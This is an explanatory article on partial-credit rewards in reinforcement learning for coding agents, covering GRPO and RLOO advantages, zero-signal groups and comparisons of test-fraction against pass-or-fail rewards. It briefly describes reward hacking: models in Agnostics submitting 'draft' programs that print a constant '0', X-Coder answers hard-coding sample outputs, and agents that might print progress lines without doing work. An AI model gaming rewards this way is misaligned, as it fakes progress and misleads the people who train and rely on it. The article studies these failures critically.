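# When partial credit helps or hurts the training of long-horizon AI agents

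## What partial credit is and how it enters agent training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader gives the result a numerical score, called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use this method to train agents, which are language models that work through a task over many steps, calling tools such as a file editor or a web browser, reading the output and choosing the next step.

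The simplest grader scores only the end result, giving 1 for a finished task and 0 for anything else. On a task of fifty or a hundred steps, an untrained agent may never finish, so every attempt earns 0, even one that fell a single line short. Partial credit is meant to fix this by rewarding the agent for completing part of the task, whether or not it finishes. Researchers disagree about whether it works. In some experiments, agents learn tasks they otherwise could not, but in others the gain fades or the model gets worse.

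### One repair task and four ways to pay for part of it

Suppose a user of a Python library reports that its date parser mishandles time zones. The agent receives the report and a copy of the repository, searches the code, edits some files, perhaps runs a few tests of its own, and stops. Its edits form a patch. One complete attempt, from report to patch, is called a rollout.

The grader then runs tests that the agent has not seen. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and pass after a correct repair, so they check the requested change. Pass-to-pass tests already pass and must keep passing, so they detect damage to other behavior. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of training for repository repair, describes the standard rule. Each test is scored 1 or 0 and the scores are multiplied, so a single failed test makes the product 0. This product is the outcome reward (also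 "binary" or "sparse" reward), and a patch that receives a 1 has achieved full success.

The test fraction, which many papers call the pass rate, is the number of tests passed divided by the total number of tests. It averages the test results instead of multiplying them, so a patch that passes three of five tests earns 0.6, while the outcome reward gives it 0. It takes almost no extra computation because the grader runs the tests anyway.

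A milestone reward gives an agent credit for reaching a defined intermediate state. In the date-parser task, that could be a script that reproduces the bug or an edit to the right file. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) applies the idea to agents that write programs to build and train a model. A program gets 0.1 for each step it completes: importing libraries, loading data, building the model, training it, and running it on the test data. A program that crashes starts from −10, so one that completes all five steps but fails to save its output still scores about −9.5, far below a program that runs to the end. A pattern matcher detects completed steps from lines printed in the terminal. A separate copy of the language model inserts the print statements, because an agent that wrote its own would have an incentive to print the lines without doing the work.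 The progress score in *TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) is a similar but finer-grained reward. It compares the agent's files after every turn with known correct intermediate states.

A checklist reward scores an agent's work against a list of yes-or-no criteria, usually with a language model as judge. For a code patch, the criteria might be that it handles daylight saving time and leaves the library's public interface unchanged. Such criteria can cover qualities that no test does, but the judge makes mistakes. If the output is structured enough, code can do the judging instead. In one cloud-cost task from Hu and colleagues, a program gives 30% of the score for finding the right resources, 30% for proposing the right action on each, 25% for accurate savings estimates and 15% for a complete report. These components are scored by degree rather than as strict yes-or-no items, but the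 principle is similar.

The last option is to score a patch by its similarity to a reference solution, normally the patch that the developers merged. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model this way. Python's standard sequence matcher compares the two patches as text and returns a number between 0 and 1, and a wrongly formatted answer receives −1. No tests have to run, so the method can use the history of public repositories without a working environment for each one. The trained model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked GitHub issues, though it generated 500 candidate patches per issue and a selection step picked the best.

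Text similarity is still a crude guide, because two correct repairs can look different and a wrong one can differ from the right one by a single character. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, calls text similarity below 0.5 unreliable guidance, and got better repairs by having a language model judge similarity in meaning. In an ablation in *Satori-SWE* (2025), a string-matching reward reduced syntax errors but did not improve the model's reasoning. *PatchBench* (2026) built a similarity measure for security patches that accounts for control flow and data flow, but warns that even on this measure a higher score does not make a patch correct. It treats scores above 0.75 as a sign that the model memorized the original.

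### How a group of attempts becomes an update

A score of 0.4 is good on a hard task and poor on an easy one, so the reward alone doesn't determine whether training should make an attempt more or less likely. Two widely used methods therefore have the model make several attempts at the same task, called a rollout group, and compare their rewards. An attempt's advantage is its reward relative to the others in the group. Training makes the attempt's text more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, with a larger advantage in either direction causing a larger change.

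Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from the 2024 paper *DeepSeekMath*, subtracts the group's mean reward μ and divides by the group's standard deviation σ:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

In practice a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, adapted for language models from earlier work by Kool and colleagues, subtracts the mean of the *other* rollouts and does not divide. For a group of G rollouts:

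Aᵢ = rᵢ − (sum of the other G − 1 rewards) / (G − 1)

Subtracting that reference value does not bias the update, because the value does not depend on the rollout being judged. GRPO's division by σ, however, gives some tasks more weight in training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that σ is small where nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail, so those tasks get larger advantages. With 16 attempts and an outcome reward, a lone success gets an advantage of +3.87 under GRPO, compared with +1 for each success in a group that is half right. Under RLOO, the advantages are 1.00 and 0.53.

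Suppose the date-parser task has five hidden tests and four rollouts all fail, passing one, two, two and three tests.

| Tests passed | Outcome reward | Advantage from outcome reward | Test fraction | GRPO advantage from test fraction | RLOO advantage from test fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | −1.41 | −0.27 |
| 2 of 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 of 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
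| 3 of 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | +1.41 | +0.27 |

With the outcome reward, every attempt's reward equals the mean, so all four advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the attempts. With test fractions, the mean is 0.4, the deviations are −0.2, 0, 0 and +0.2, and σ is the square root of 0.08/4, or about 0.141. Dividing the deviations by σ gives advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. (Software that divides by G − 1 when computing σ gives ±1.22.) Training now makes the patch that passes three tests more likely and the patch that passes one test less likely.

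GRPO discards the size of the gap between scores. If the four fractions had been 0.38, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.42, GRPO's advantages would still be −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, while RLOO's would shrink to about ±0.03. With GRPO, a small difference that may be noise therefore produces the same advantages as a large one. Giving partial credit a small weight doesn't help. Hu and colleagues note that in a group without a success, the weight cancels out and the partial score becomes the whole objective.

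Partial credit also changes groups that do contain a success. If a correct patch replaces one of the two-test patches, the test fractions become 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1. With the outcome reward, the correct patch gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58, however many tests it passed. With test fractions as the reward, GRPO gives advantages of −1.18, −0.51, +0.17 and +1.52. This ranks the failures, but it also gives the failed patch that scored 0.6 a positive advantage, so training makes that patch more likely.

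### How often a group teaches nothing

A zero-signal group is a rollout group in which every attempt gets the same reward. If the agent solves a task with probability p and the attempts are independent, all G attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^G. With G = 8, that is 66% at p = 0.05 and 92% at p = 0.01. Larger groups help but require more attempts, and even with 16 attempts at p = 0.05, the probability is still 44%. Under the outcome reward, a group in which every attempt succeeds, which happens with probability p^G, also has no differences in reward to learn from.

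A trainer can discard such groups and draw new ones until the batch is full. This keeps every update informative but requires more sampling. By the same formula, the trainer needs to draw about three groups of eight for each useful one at p = 0.05, and about thirteen at p = 0.01.

Real training sets mix easy and hard tasks, which produces more zero-signal groups than the average p suggests. If every task had p = 0.5, fewer than 1% of groups of eight would be zero-signal. If half the tasks had p = 0.99 and the other half p = 0.01, the average would still be 0.5, but 92% of groups would carry no signal. Because (1 − p)^G and p^G both curve upward as functions of p, spreading the tasks' values of p around a given average always raises the expected share of zero-signal groups. This also applies at low averages. If one task in ten has p = 0.5 and the rest have p = 0, the average is 0.05 and 90%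 of groups are zero-signal, compared with 66% if every task had p = 0.05.

Partial credit can produce nonzero advantages in only some of these groups. If every attempt succeeds, all test fractions equal 1 and the advantages remain zero. They also remain zero if every attempt fails with the same partial score, perhaps because every patch breaks at the same import. The average success rate is therefore a poor guide to how much partial credit could add. The useful measure is the share of groups in which every attempt fails but the partial scores differ.

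### Starting, speeding up and ending higher

Studies of partial credit often report one comparison and draw from it an answer to three separate questions.

If the success rate p is exactly zero on every task, the outcome reward never produces a signal, so learning can't start from it. Any partial credit that varies within a group will at least change the model, though not necessarily toward success. If p is 0.01, about 8% of groups of eight attempts still contain a success, so learning can start without partial credit, but slowly.

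Comparing two learning curves at the same number of updates or, better, the same amount of computation shows whether one reward leads to faster learning than another. A reward can speed up learning without improving the final result. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that rewarding the fraction of tests passed gave an early lead in their main experiment, but the lead then faded. If they had stopped sooner, this reward would have looked clearly better.

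Is final full success higher? That requires training both arms until they level off, and it also depends on how many tries the agent gets. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts achieves full success. To estimate it, a tester runs n attempts per task, counts the c successes, and computes the chance that a random draw of k attempts contains at least one of them:

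pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With two successes in eight attempts, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is 0.79. The choice of k matters because it separates reliability from breadth. A model that always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half has a pass@1 of 0.5 and a pass@8 of 0.5. A model that solves each task half the time has the same pass@1 and a pass@8 above 0.99. A training method can therefore raise pass@1 while it lowers pass@8, by making the model steadier on tasks it could already do and closing off the rest.

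### When the better score belongs to the worse attempt

All of this assumes that a higher partial score marks an attempt that is closer to a solution. Reward fidelity is the degree to which that is true. The assumption can fail in the date-parser task if the repository has a more realistic suite, with the five fail-to-pass tests and 95 pass-to-pass tests. One rollout changes nothing, so it fails the five and passes the 95, for a test fraction of 0.95. Another gets the time-zone logic right but renames a helper function that twelve of the old tests import, so it passes 88 tests and scores 0.88. The second rollout is one line from full success, yet the comparison within the group favors the first, which made no progress. A model trained on enough groups like this learns to leave the code unchanged.

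Xu and colleagues trace such misrankings in repository repair to three features of test suites. Many tests may check one function, so a patch that repairs it gains more than a patch that repairs three lightly tested ones. Pass-to-pass tests usually far outnumber fail-to-pass tests, and easy tests outnumber hard ones. Tests that every rollout in the group passes don't affect the advantages under GRPO, because they shift and compress all the scores in the same way and GRPO's normalization undoes both. If all four patches in the table above had also kept the 95 old tests intact, their fractions would be 0.96, 0.97, 0.97 and 0.98. The GRPO advantages would be unchanged, while the RLOO advantages would be twenty times smaller. The ranking goes wrong when some patches pass old tests that others fail.

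Partial credit can also favor the wrong attempt in single-program coding. One problem that Li and colleagues examined asked for the product, modulo 12345, of all the other cells for each cell of a grid. A brute-force program that multiplied everything into one huge integer passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time, while a program with a sounder approach and a small logical error passed fewer. To measure how common this was, the researchers had another language model, DeepSeek-R1, sort failed programs into those that a small fix could save and those with the wrong approach. For 318 tasks, the group of programs included both kinds, and in 116 of these (36%) the best-scoring program with the wrong approach outscored the best-scoring fixable one. DeepSeek-R1 compared programs with a single reference solution and counted a "different core algorithm" as a wrong approach, so it may have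 misclassified some legitimate alternatives. Even after a generous correction for this, scoring programs by the fraction of tests passed would often favor the wrong approach.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that an added reward leaves the best policy unchanged if it is a difference of potentials, F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ assigns a number to every state, s and s′ are the states before and after a step, and γ is the discount on later rewards. Any other added reward may make a worse policy score best, unless more is known about the environment. Klassen (2016), a set of lecture slides on the theorem also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a standard cautionary case in which an agent on a simulated bicycle was rewarded for riding toward a goal but not penalized for riding away, so it rode in circles.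 With a difference of potentials, the agent would lose the added reward when it rode back, so circling would gain it nothing. Most training of language agents applies no discount, and for γ = 1 the theorem also requires the potential of the final state to be zero. The added rewards then sum to −Φ(s₀) over a whole rollout, where s₀ is the starting state. That sum is the same for every attempt at a task, so it cancels when total rewards are compared within a group. Most partial credit for language agents fails this condition because it rewards the state in which the attempt ends, such as the fraction of tests the final patch passes. Hu and colleagues deliberately keep that final reward because without it, the attempts in every all-fail group would again have identical rewards. So when each rollout gets a single total score, partial credit cannot both give these groups a training signal and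 keep the 1999 guarantee.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The reward affects much of the rest of training, so two runs that seem to differ only in their reward may differ in many other ways. To isolate the effect of partial credit, a comparison has to hold the following constant.

- The starting model and the training tasks. Together they determine the spread of p, and with it how many groups the outcome reward wastes.
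- Compute, which means rollouts and tokens as well as updates. If the trainer replaces zero-signal groups, the outcome-reward arm may consume several times as many attempts for the same number of updates.
- The learning rate. Under RLOO a reward with smaller differences produces smaller updates, so a switch of reward can act as a hidden change of learning rate. Ideally each arm gets the same tuning effort.
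- The advantage method. GRPO enlarges small differences in partial score and RLOO does not, so a result under one need not carry over to the other.
- Random seeds, several per arm. Many of the differences in dispute are only a point or two, and two runs of the same recipe can differ by that much. Much of the literature has a single run per arm; the training settings of Hu and colleagues, for example, list one seed.
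- Evaluation by full success, on tasks outside the training set. An agent trained on test fractions may well score higher on test fractions, and that says nothing about whether it finishes more tasks.

Li and colleagues come close to this standard. They trained both conditions for 768 updates at the same constant learning rate, using batches of 64 problems with 16 rollouts per problem. They repeated the comparison under GRPO and RLOO and scored the results by pass@k on held-out problems.

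## Test fraction against pass-or-fail in single-program coding

Li and colleagues ran the best-controlled comparison of test fractions with the outcome reward, but it does not involve agents. Their models read a programming-contest problem, reason about it and write a single program, without searching a repository, calling tools or reacting to error messages. The researchers list agentic software work among the settings they did not test.

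The result is still relevant to agents because the training algorithm calculates an attempt's advantage the same way whether the attempt took one step or a hundred. Xu and colleagues, who did train agents on repository repair, also found that test fractions did not beat the outcome reward.

In single-program coding, the test fraction avoids the worst problem it has in repository repair, because there are no pass-to-pass tests and an empty answer scores almost nothing. But partial credit also has less to add than it might on a fifty-step task, because the models can already solve many contest problems and learn from those successes with the outcome reward.

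### Design of the experiment

The training set has 3,521 problems, 2,641 from LeetCodeDataset and 880 from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems labeled by release date. The test set has 403 newer problems, 228 from LeetCodeDataset and 175 from LiveCodeBench. Two of the three starting models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-4B, write out long reasoning before they answer. The third, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, is an ordinary instruction-following model. All three were trained using GRPO with each reward, and the DeepSeek model was also trained using RLOO.

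Training was strictly on-policy, so each batch came from the current model and was used for only one update. Each run made 768 updates, generating about 786,000 programs and going through the training problems about 14 times. Both arms had the same number of attempts, including the all-fail groups that provided no training signal in the outcome-reward arm. Extra sampling for the outcome reward therefore does not explain the parity described below.

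### An early lead that does not last

With GRPO, the DeepSeek model at first learned faster from test fractions. The lead then shrank, and these are the scores at the end of training, in percent of test problems:

| Model and method | pass@1, outcome reward | pass@1, test fraction | pass@16, outcome reward | pass@16, test fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
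| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

At pass@1, the test fraction nearly ties with pass-or-fail in three rows and loses in one. At pass@16, it trails in every row, by 1.7 to 2.3 points.

No single gap here is decisive, since one percentage point is only about four test problems. In the first row, the outcome-reward model solved 231 problems at least once in 16 tries and the test-fraction model solved 224. Of these, 15 were solved only by the outcome-reward model and 8 only by the test-fraction model. If the two models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. That estimate leaves out variation between training runs, and Li and colleagues report no repeated seeds. The pass@16 result is somewhat more convincing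 because it favors outcome reward in all four rows, though the rows share a test set and two of them share a starting model. Together, the results suggest that test fractions gave no lasting benefit and may have slightly narrowed the range of problems the model could solve.

The early lead was much weaker under RLOO. The researchers suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages of partly correct programs while full successes are scarce. The fixed learning rate may also have contributed, since test fractions usually produce smaller updates under RLOO and the researchers did not tune the rate for each reward.

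### Other training runs

A larger model gave a similar result. *Magistral* (Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a report on reasoning models from the French developer Mistral, compared the two rewards on a 24-billion-parameter model over 250 steps. Mistral's trainer discards groups of answers that all receive the same reward. With test fractions it discarded only a third as much data, so training ran faster, but the final model scored 2% lower on LiveCodeBench than the one trained on pass-or-fail. Its answers also lengthened more slowly during training, which may partly explain the lower score, since the report identifies longer reasoning as the main source of improvement. Mistral normalized advantages over a minibatch instead of within each group, so GRPO's magnification of small differences within a group is probably not the whole cause. Both runs had the same number of steps, but the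 test-fraction run used less computation per step, so it could have trained for longer with equal total computation.

*Klear-Reasoner* (2025), a report on an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, has the opposite result. After 100 steps, a model trained on test fractions scored 61.0 on LiveCodeBench, against 59.2 with the pass-or-fail reward. The report also cites a higher average reward during training as an advantage, but the scoring guarantees this, because a program's test fraction can never be lower than its pass-or-fail score. The 1.8-point benchmark gain is real evidence, but it comes from a short run. If the comparison used the batch settings of the main run, each arm generated at most about 102,000 programs, roughly an eighth as many as in the comparison above. Li and colleagues also saw a lead at that stage, but it later faded.

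Faulty tests are another possible explanation for the disagreement. *Klear-Reasoner* found that some tests in public datasets reject correct code. One such test makes every correct program for that problem a failure under the outcome reward, but only slightly lowers each score under the test fraction. *X-Coder* (2026) makes this argument for its own test-fraction reward. It trains on synthetic problems and tests, and an estimated 5.27% of the individual tests have a wrong label. If those errors were independent, only about a third of problems with 20 tests would have a fully correct suite, and the outcome reward would reject correct solutions to the rest. Errors probably cluster in certain problems, which would leave more suites clean. All programs in a group also face the same tests, so an error that affects them all equally partly cancels when their scores are compared, but an error that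 affects only some of them does not. Li and colleagues were unlikely to see this benefit on their LeetCode problems, because the tests had been verified by running reference solutions in a sandbox. Whether the test fraction is better when tests are noisy therefore remains unresolved.

### Two attempted repairs

If the trouble is that easy tests count as much as hard ones, giving hard tests more weight might fix it. Li and colleagues tried this on the DeepSeek model with GRPO, following a scheme from Xiaomi's MiMo report. They had three models of different strength write solutions to each problem and recorded how often each test was passed, counting the stronger models' results more heavily. Within each problem, the third of tests with the lowest pass rates counted as hard and received the largest weights. The reward was the weighted share of tests passed. The trained model reached 40.4% pass@1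 and 55.3% pass@16, both slightly below the results with the plain test fraction. MiMo's exact weights are not public, so the experiment tests the general idea rather than Xiaomi's version.

The other repair used test fractions for the first 256 updates and the outcome reward for the remaining 512. This should keep the fast start and remove the influence of misleading scores later. The run ended at 40.6% pass@1 and 57.8% pass@16, against 40.6% and 57.6% for the outcome reward throughout. So the switch did no harm, and the loss of breadth under test fractions did not appear, but the early lead had disappeared by the end of training. The switch could still help a developer who has to stop training before the curves level off.

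### Where one update points

Li and colleagues first ruled out one explanation for why the denser reward failed to help. If programs tended to pass all of a problem's tests or none, test fractions would nearly all be 0 or 1 and would add nothing to pass-or-fail. Among groups with any difference in reward, however, 77.5% contained at least three distinct scores, and 47.2% of the programs scored strictly between 0 and 1.

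They then used what they call a gradient probe to check whether updates based on partial scores move the model toward correct programs.

1. Take an early checkpoint from a GRPO run with test fractions, and select problems on which all 16 programs in the group failed.
2. Have DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, write solutions until one passes every test. Call this program y\*, and drop the problem if none is found. This left 392 problems.
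3. Compute the advantages Aᵢ of the 16 failed programs yᵢ from their test fractions, and make one small update of the model's parameters θ for problem x, with step size η:

θ′ = θ + η Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

4. Measure how much this changed the log-probability of the correct program, relative to its length:

Δ = log π_θ′(y\* | x) − log π_θ(y\* | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model writes y when given x. A positive Δ means the update made the correct program more likely. The correct program is used only for this measurement, not for training.

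The values of Δ clustered tightly around zero, and under the outcome reward they would be exactly zero. Partial credit therefore barely moved the model toward the known solution, even in the groups where it is supposed to help. When the researchers added a rewritten version of y\* with a reward of 1 to each group, the probability of y\* rose noticeably under both rewards.

A short calculation helps to interpret this. For a small step,

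Δ ≈ η Σ Aᵢkᵢ

where kᵢ is the inner product of the gradients for yᵢ and y\*, that is, how strongly training on failed program i alone would raise the probability of the correct one. GRPO's advantages sum to zero. If all 16 programs had the same kᵢ, Δ would therefore vanish whatever their scores. It is clearly positive only when the programs with higher scores are also the ones with higher kᵢ. The probe is thus a measure of reward fidelity, but a value near zero has two possible causes. The test fraction may rank the programs badly, or the programs may hardly differ in how much the model can learn from them.

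A second probe on 20 randomly chosen problems updated the model on each program separately. In many groups, some programs raised the probability of y\* and others lowered it. The researchers call this gradient conflict and blame it for the weak overall effect. The formula suggests caution about that explanation, because mixed signs would appear even under a perfect ranking. Programs for the same problem have much in common, so most kᵢ may well be positive. When kᵢ is positive, a program with a negative advantage lowers the probability of y\*, and every GRPO group with unequal scores contains programs with negative advantages.

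The comparison with an added correct program also favors full successes. A rewritten copy of y\* shares most of its logic with y\*, so training on the copy will almost certainly make y\* more likely. Training on a correct program that the model found by itself, perhaps with another algorithm, might raise the probability of y\* much less. A fairer comparison would use groups in which the model had produced its own success.

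The probe measures a single training step, which limits what it can show. Its method comes from research on learning dynamics, such as *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), which studies how training on one response changes the probability of another. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) argues that analyses of individual updates miss the cumulative change over a whole run. However, *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites a finding by Ren and Sutherland, whose method the probe follows, that the relative influence of one training example on another stays roughly stable during fine-tuning. If this holds, an early step gives some evidence about later ones. The probe still can't show whether learning carries over from one problem to another, because it measures each problem only against its own solution.

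The learning curves give reason to doubt that partial scores taught the model nothing. Test fractions sped up learning at the start, which the researchers attribute to GRPO giving more weight to partly correct programs. If they are right, at least some of those updates were useful. Small shifts may add up over hundreds of steps, or the benefit may have come from groups that contained a success, which the probe excluded.

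### How the scores rank failed programs

The programs themselves give more direct evidence of bad ranking. In the grid problem described earlier, a fast solution takes each cell and multiplies the product of the cells before it by the product of the cells after it, keeping only remainders. The brute-force program divides the full product by each cell in turn. GRPO gave this program a large positive advantage for passing most of the tests and gave the more promising program with the logical error a negative one, so the update made the slow method more likely and the promising one less likely.

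Li and colleagues looked for this pattern in all 392 groups, using DeepSeek-R1's labels for the failed programs. In 225 groups (57%), at least one program with the wrong approach had a positive advantage and at least one fixable program had a negative one.

That number makes the problem look worse than it is, because a group of 16 meets the criterion with a single program of each kind. If a group had four fixable programs and four with the wrong approach, and coin tosses decided the signs of their advantages, it would meet the criterion 88% of the time. A better measure is the share of mixed groups in which a program with the wrong approach had the best score among failed programs of these two kinds, which was 36%, as noted earlier. If scores were unrelated to the labels and both kinds were equally common, that share would be about half. The test fraction therefore seems to carry only a little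 information about which failed program is closer to a solution.

The labels also vary with the judge and the prompt. The researchers repeated the analysis with four versions of the judging prompt and with GPT-5.4 as a second judge. The wrong approach still ranked first in 29% to 37% of groups. The share of groups with conflicting advantages fell to between 21.5% and 26.6% with GPT-5.4, and to 21.7% when DeepSeek-R1 used a stricter definition of the wrong approach. The researchers conclude that neither finding depends on the judge. That holds for the ranking of the best programs, but the prevalence of conflict drops by more than half.

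Whether a slow program counts as a wrong approach is also debatable. To reward slow programs, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, a study led from Meta, gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed every test with an input below a certain length. They trained separate models with limits from 100 characters upward, and one on the full tests. Models with looser limits wrote more programs that ran out of time or memory on hard LiveCodeBench problems, while models with stricter limits produced more wrong answers. The share of problems solved stayed almost the same. When the researchers allowed a hundred times the normal running time, 16% to 40% of the programs that had run out of time or memory passed the full suite.

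In one of their cases, the problem was to find where a set of falling bars comes to rest on a grid. Both the loosely and the strictly trained model began with a fast method that gave wrong answers. The loosely trained model then switched to brute force, simulating the fall step by step, and solved the problem in all five attempts, while the strictly trained one kept adjusting the fast method and never solved it. On another problem, about large palindromes, only the strictly trained model found an algorithm fast enough to pass. So rewarding brute force changed which problems a model solved more than how many. Zheng and colleagues found the same trade-off with models of 7 and 32 billion parameters and, at the larger size, with an agent working in a terminal. Their reward differs from a test fraction because it gives a slow program full credit. But if full credit for slow programs left the solve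 rate unchanged, such programs probably can't explain the whole shortfall at pass@16.

Partial credit does much more harm when it is very easy to earn. In *Agnostics* (2025), a project on teaching models less common programming languages, Qwen3-4B received 0.2 for any Lua program that ran without an error but gave a wrong answer, and 1 for passing all tests. The partial reward rose faster than the full one. Models began to announce a "draft" and submit programs that ignored the problem, such as ones that printed a fixed "0". They ended up scoring well below a model that the same project trained without the partial reward. A test fraction is harder to earn this way because a constant output passes few tests, but the behavior still occurs. In 700 answers from its model, *X-Coder* found 60 that hard-coded sample answers or guessed a constant, and 59 of these failed all the hidden tests. There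 was no model trained on a pass-or-fail reward for comparison, so this 8.6% rate can't be attributed to partial credit.

### Problems already within reach

The 24-billion-parameter result from Rastogi and colleagues makes it less likely that only small models fail to benefit from partial credit. The choice of problems limits the evidence more seriously. By the end of training with the outcome reward alone, the DeepSeek model solved about 77% of its training problems in at least one attempt, so partial credit could improve final performance mainly on the rest.

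The choice of reward made almost no difference on the training problems either. The two GRPO runs had the same result on 97% of them, with 2,650 solved by both and 774 by neither. Of the other 97 problems, one run solved 52 and the other solved 45, which is about what two runs with the same reward might produce. If test fractions had helped the model learn hard problems, the test-fraction run should have solved a substantial part of the 774.

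This is weaker evidence about truly unsolved tasks than it looks. The 774 problems were mixed into a training set of mostly easier problems, and some may have had faulty tests that no program could pass. The reward-density figures also combine groups with and without a full pass, so they don't show what share of groups had no full pass but different partial scores, which is the share that matters most. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a staged reward much like the 256-update switch did help in training on problems from synthetic families that the starting model had failed to solve in a large number of attempts.

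## Tasks the model never solves and tasks it sometimes solves

The models could solve most of the contest problems in the last section, but *RL Grokking Recipe* trains a model on problems for which it had never produced a correct program. These problems are one family in DELTA, a benchmark of artificial programming problems that the paper introduces. The model learned nothing without partial credit, but reached nearly 100% when training included a short period of it. Software agents can usually solve between a tenth and a third of their tasks when this kind of training starts, and developers have improved them a great deal with outcome rewards alone.

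### A puzzle family with no successes

The family comes from Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the colored tape they carry. The researchers turned the game into a small programming language that no model could have seen before. One kind of instruction removes the first color on the tape and routes the robot by that color, and another adds a color to the end. In the HAS puzzles, the factory must accept only robots whose tape contains a given pattern, such as green-green-red-blue-blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

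DELTA then trained this model with GRPO on 742 HAS puzzles, using three reward schedules. With the outcome reward, the model never started learning. With the fraction of tests passed as the reward, the partial score rose for about 100 steps and then flattened, while fewer than 0.01% of programs passed every test. The third schedule started with the fraction of tests passed as a warm-up and then switched to the outcome reward. Full success stayed below 1% for about 450 steps after the switch, then climbed abruptly to nearly 100%, and the model also solved the 100 puzzles held back for testing. The paper calls this jump "grokking", although the word originally described models that memorize their training data and only much later generalize, whereas here the jump is in success on the training puzzles themselves.

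The warm-up only had to make correct solutions a little less rare. Each training step produces 768 programs, 16 for each of 48 puzzles. If one program in 10,000 is correct, the model finds a solution about once every 13 steps, and if one in 100 is correct, it finds about eight per step. The measured starting rate was 0%, but 12,800 failures in a row on the test puzzles are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.02%. Once the model solves some HAS puzzles, it can easily learn to solve others, because much the same method works on all of them. This probably explains why the success rate climbed so steeply, and the same would not be true of a mixed collection of repository bugs.

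It is less clear why the run rewarded only on test fractions got stuck. A factory that rejects every robot passes each test in which rejection is the right answer, so a program can earn a good deal of partial credit without checking for the pattern. A plateau is also weak evidence unless the run is long. The staged run looked stuck for 450 steps before it improved sharply, so a fair comparison would require running the test-fraction version for at least as many steps. The published settings list a single seed, and how long a model takes to find a rare solution could vary widely between seeds.

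### How far the warm-up carries

The same schedule failed on PREPEND, a harder Manufactoria family. The fraction of tests passed rose modestly and leveled off, and no program passed all the tests.

The paper reports the plateau and jump in three other settings: a 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model on HAS, Qwen3-4B on a task family about matching regular patterns (REGEX), and Qwen3-4B on programs that simulate bouncing balls. In the bouncing-ball setting, the researchers used only the outcome reward, with no partial credit, because the starting model could already solve some of the easiest problems. The success rate still stayed near zero for a long stretch before rising to about 70% around step 200. A long plateau followed by a jump therefore doesn't show that a warm-up was needed. On REGEX, performance later collapsed when training continued past its peak.

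The paper also uses REGEX to test a small but nonzero starting success rate. A run trained on the outcome reward from the beginning improved slowly and sometimes got worse, while a run with a 100-step warm-up improved faster and more steadily. This is only one pair of training curves on one family, but it suggests that partial credit can help even when the starting success rate is slightly above zero. Li and colleagues found no lasting gain from a similar two-stage schedule on problems that the model could already largely solve.

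The researchers also found an alternative to partial credit for HAS. They trained the model on three basic families, then on REGEX, and finally on HAS, which it mastered almost completely. When they replaced REGEX with a similarly difficult family about comparing numbers, the model's success rate on HAS stayed low. HAS and REGEX both involve finding patterns, so easier problems seem to help only if they exercise the skill that the hard ones need. A warm-up with partial credit has the practical advantage of not requiring such a family.

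Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, reported a less favorable result for partial credit. On a graph-search task that their starting model never solved, they tried methods with denser rewards, incentives for diverse answers and finer credit assignment. The model did not start to improve with any of these methods, but it did when they added easier examples of the task, without changing the algorithm. They wrote their own versions of several methods because official code was unavailable, so some of the failures may be due to the implementation. Still, along with PREPEND, their result shows that a varying reward does not guarantee that the model will learn to solve the task.

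Once the model has found a few solutions, other methods can make the jump happen earlier. In the HAS experiment, replaying up to three of the most recent successful programs for a puzzle in that puzzle's rollout group did this, although the model then took longer to converge. Showing the model its failed tests and letting it continue also made the jump happen earlier, but training became less stable. Replay can speed up learning but can't start it, because it needs at least one earlier success.

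### Software agents that start with some successes

In software repair, the first large gains from outcome rewards came in 2025. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) at Nebius trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The model initially solved about 11% of SWE-bench Verified, and its main problem was badly formatted commands. The team therefore ran it ten times on each of 7,249 training tasks and fine-tuned it on the 6,548 attempts that passed the tests. This step, called rejection fine-tuning, nearly doubled the score before reinforcement learning began.

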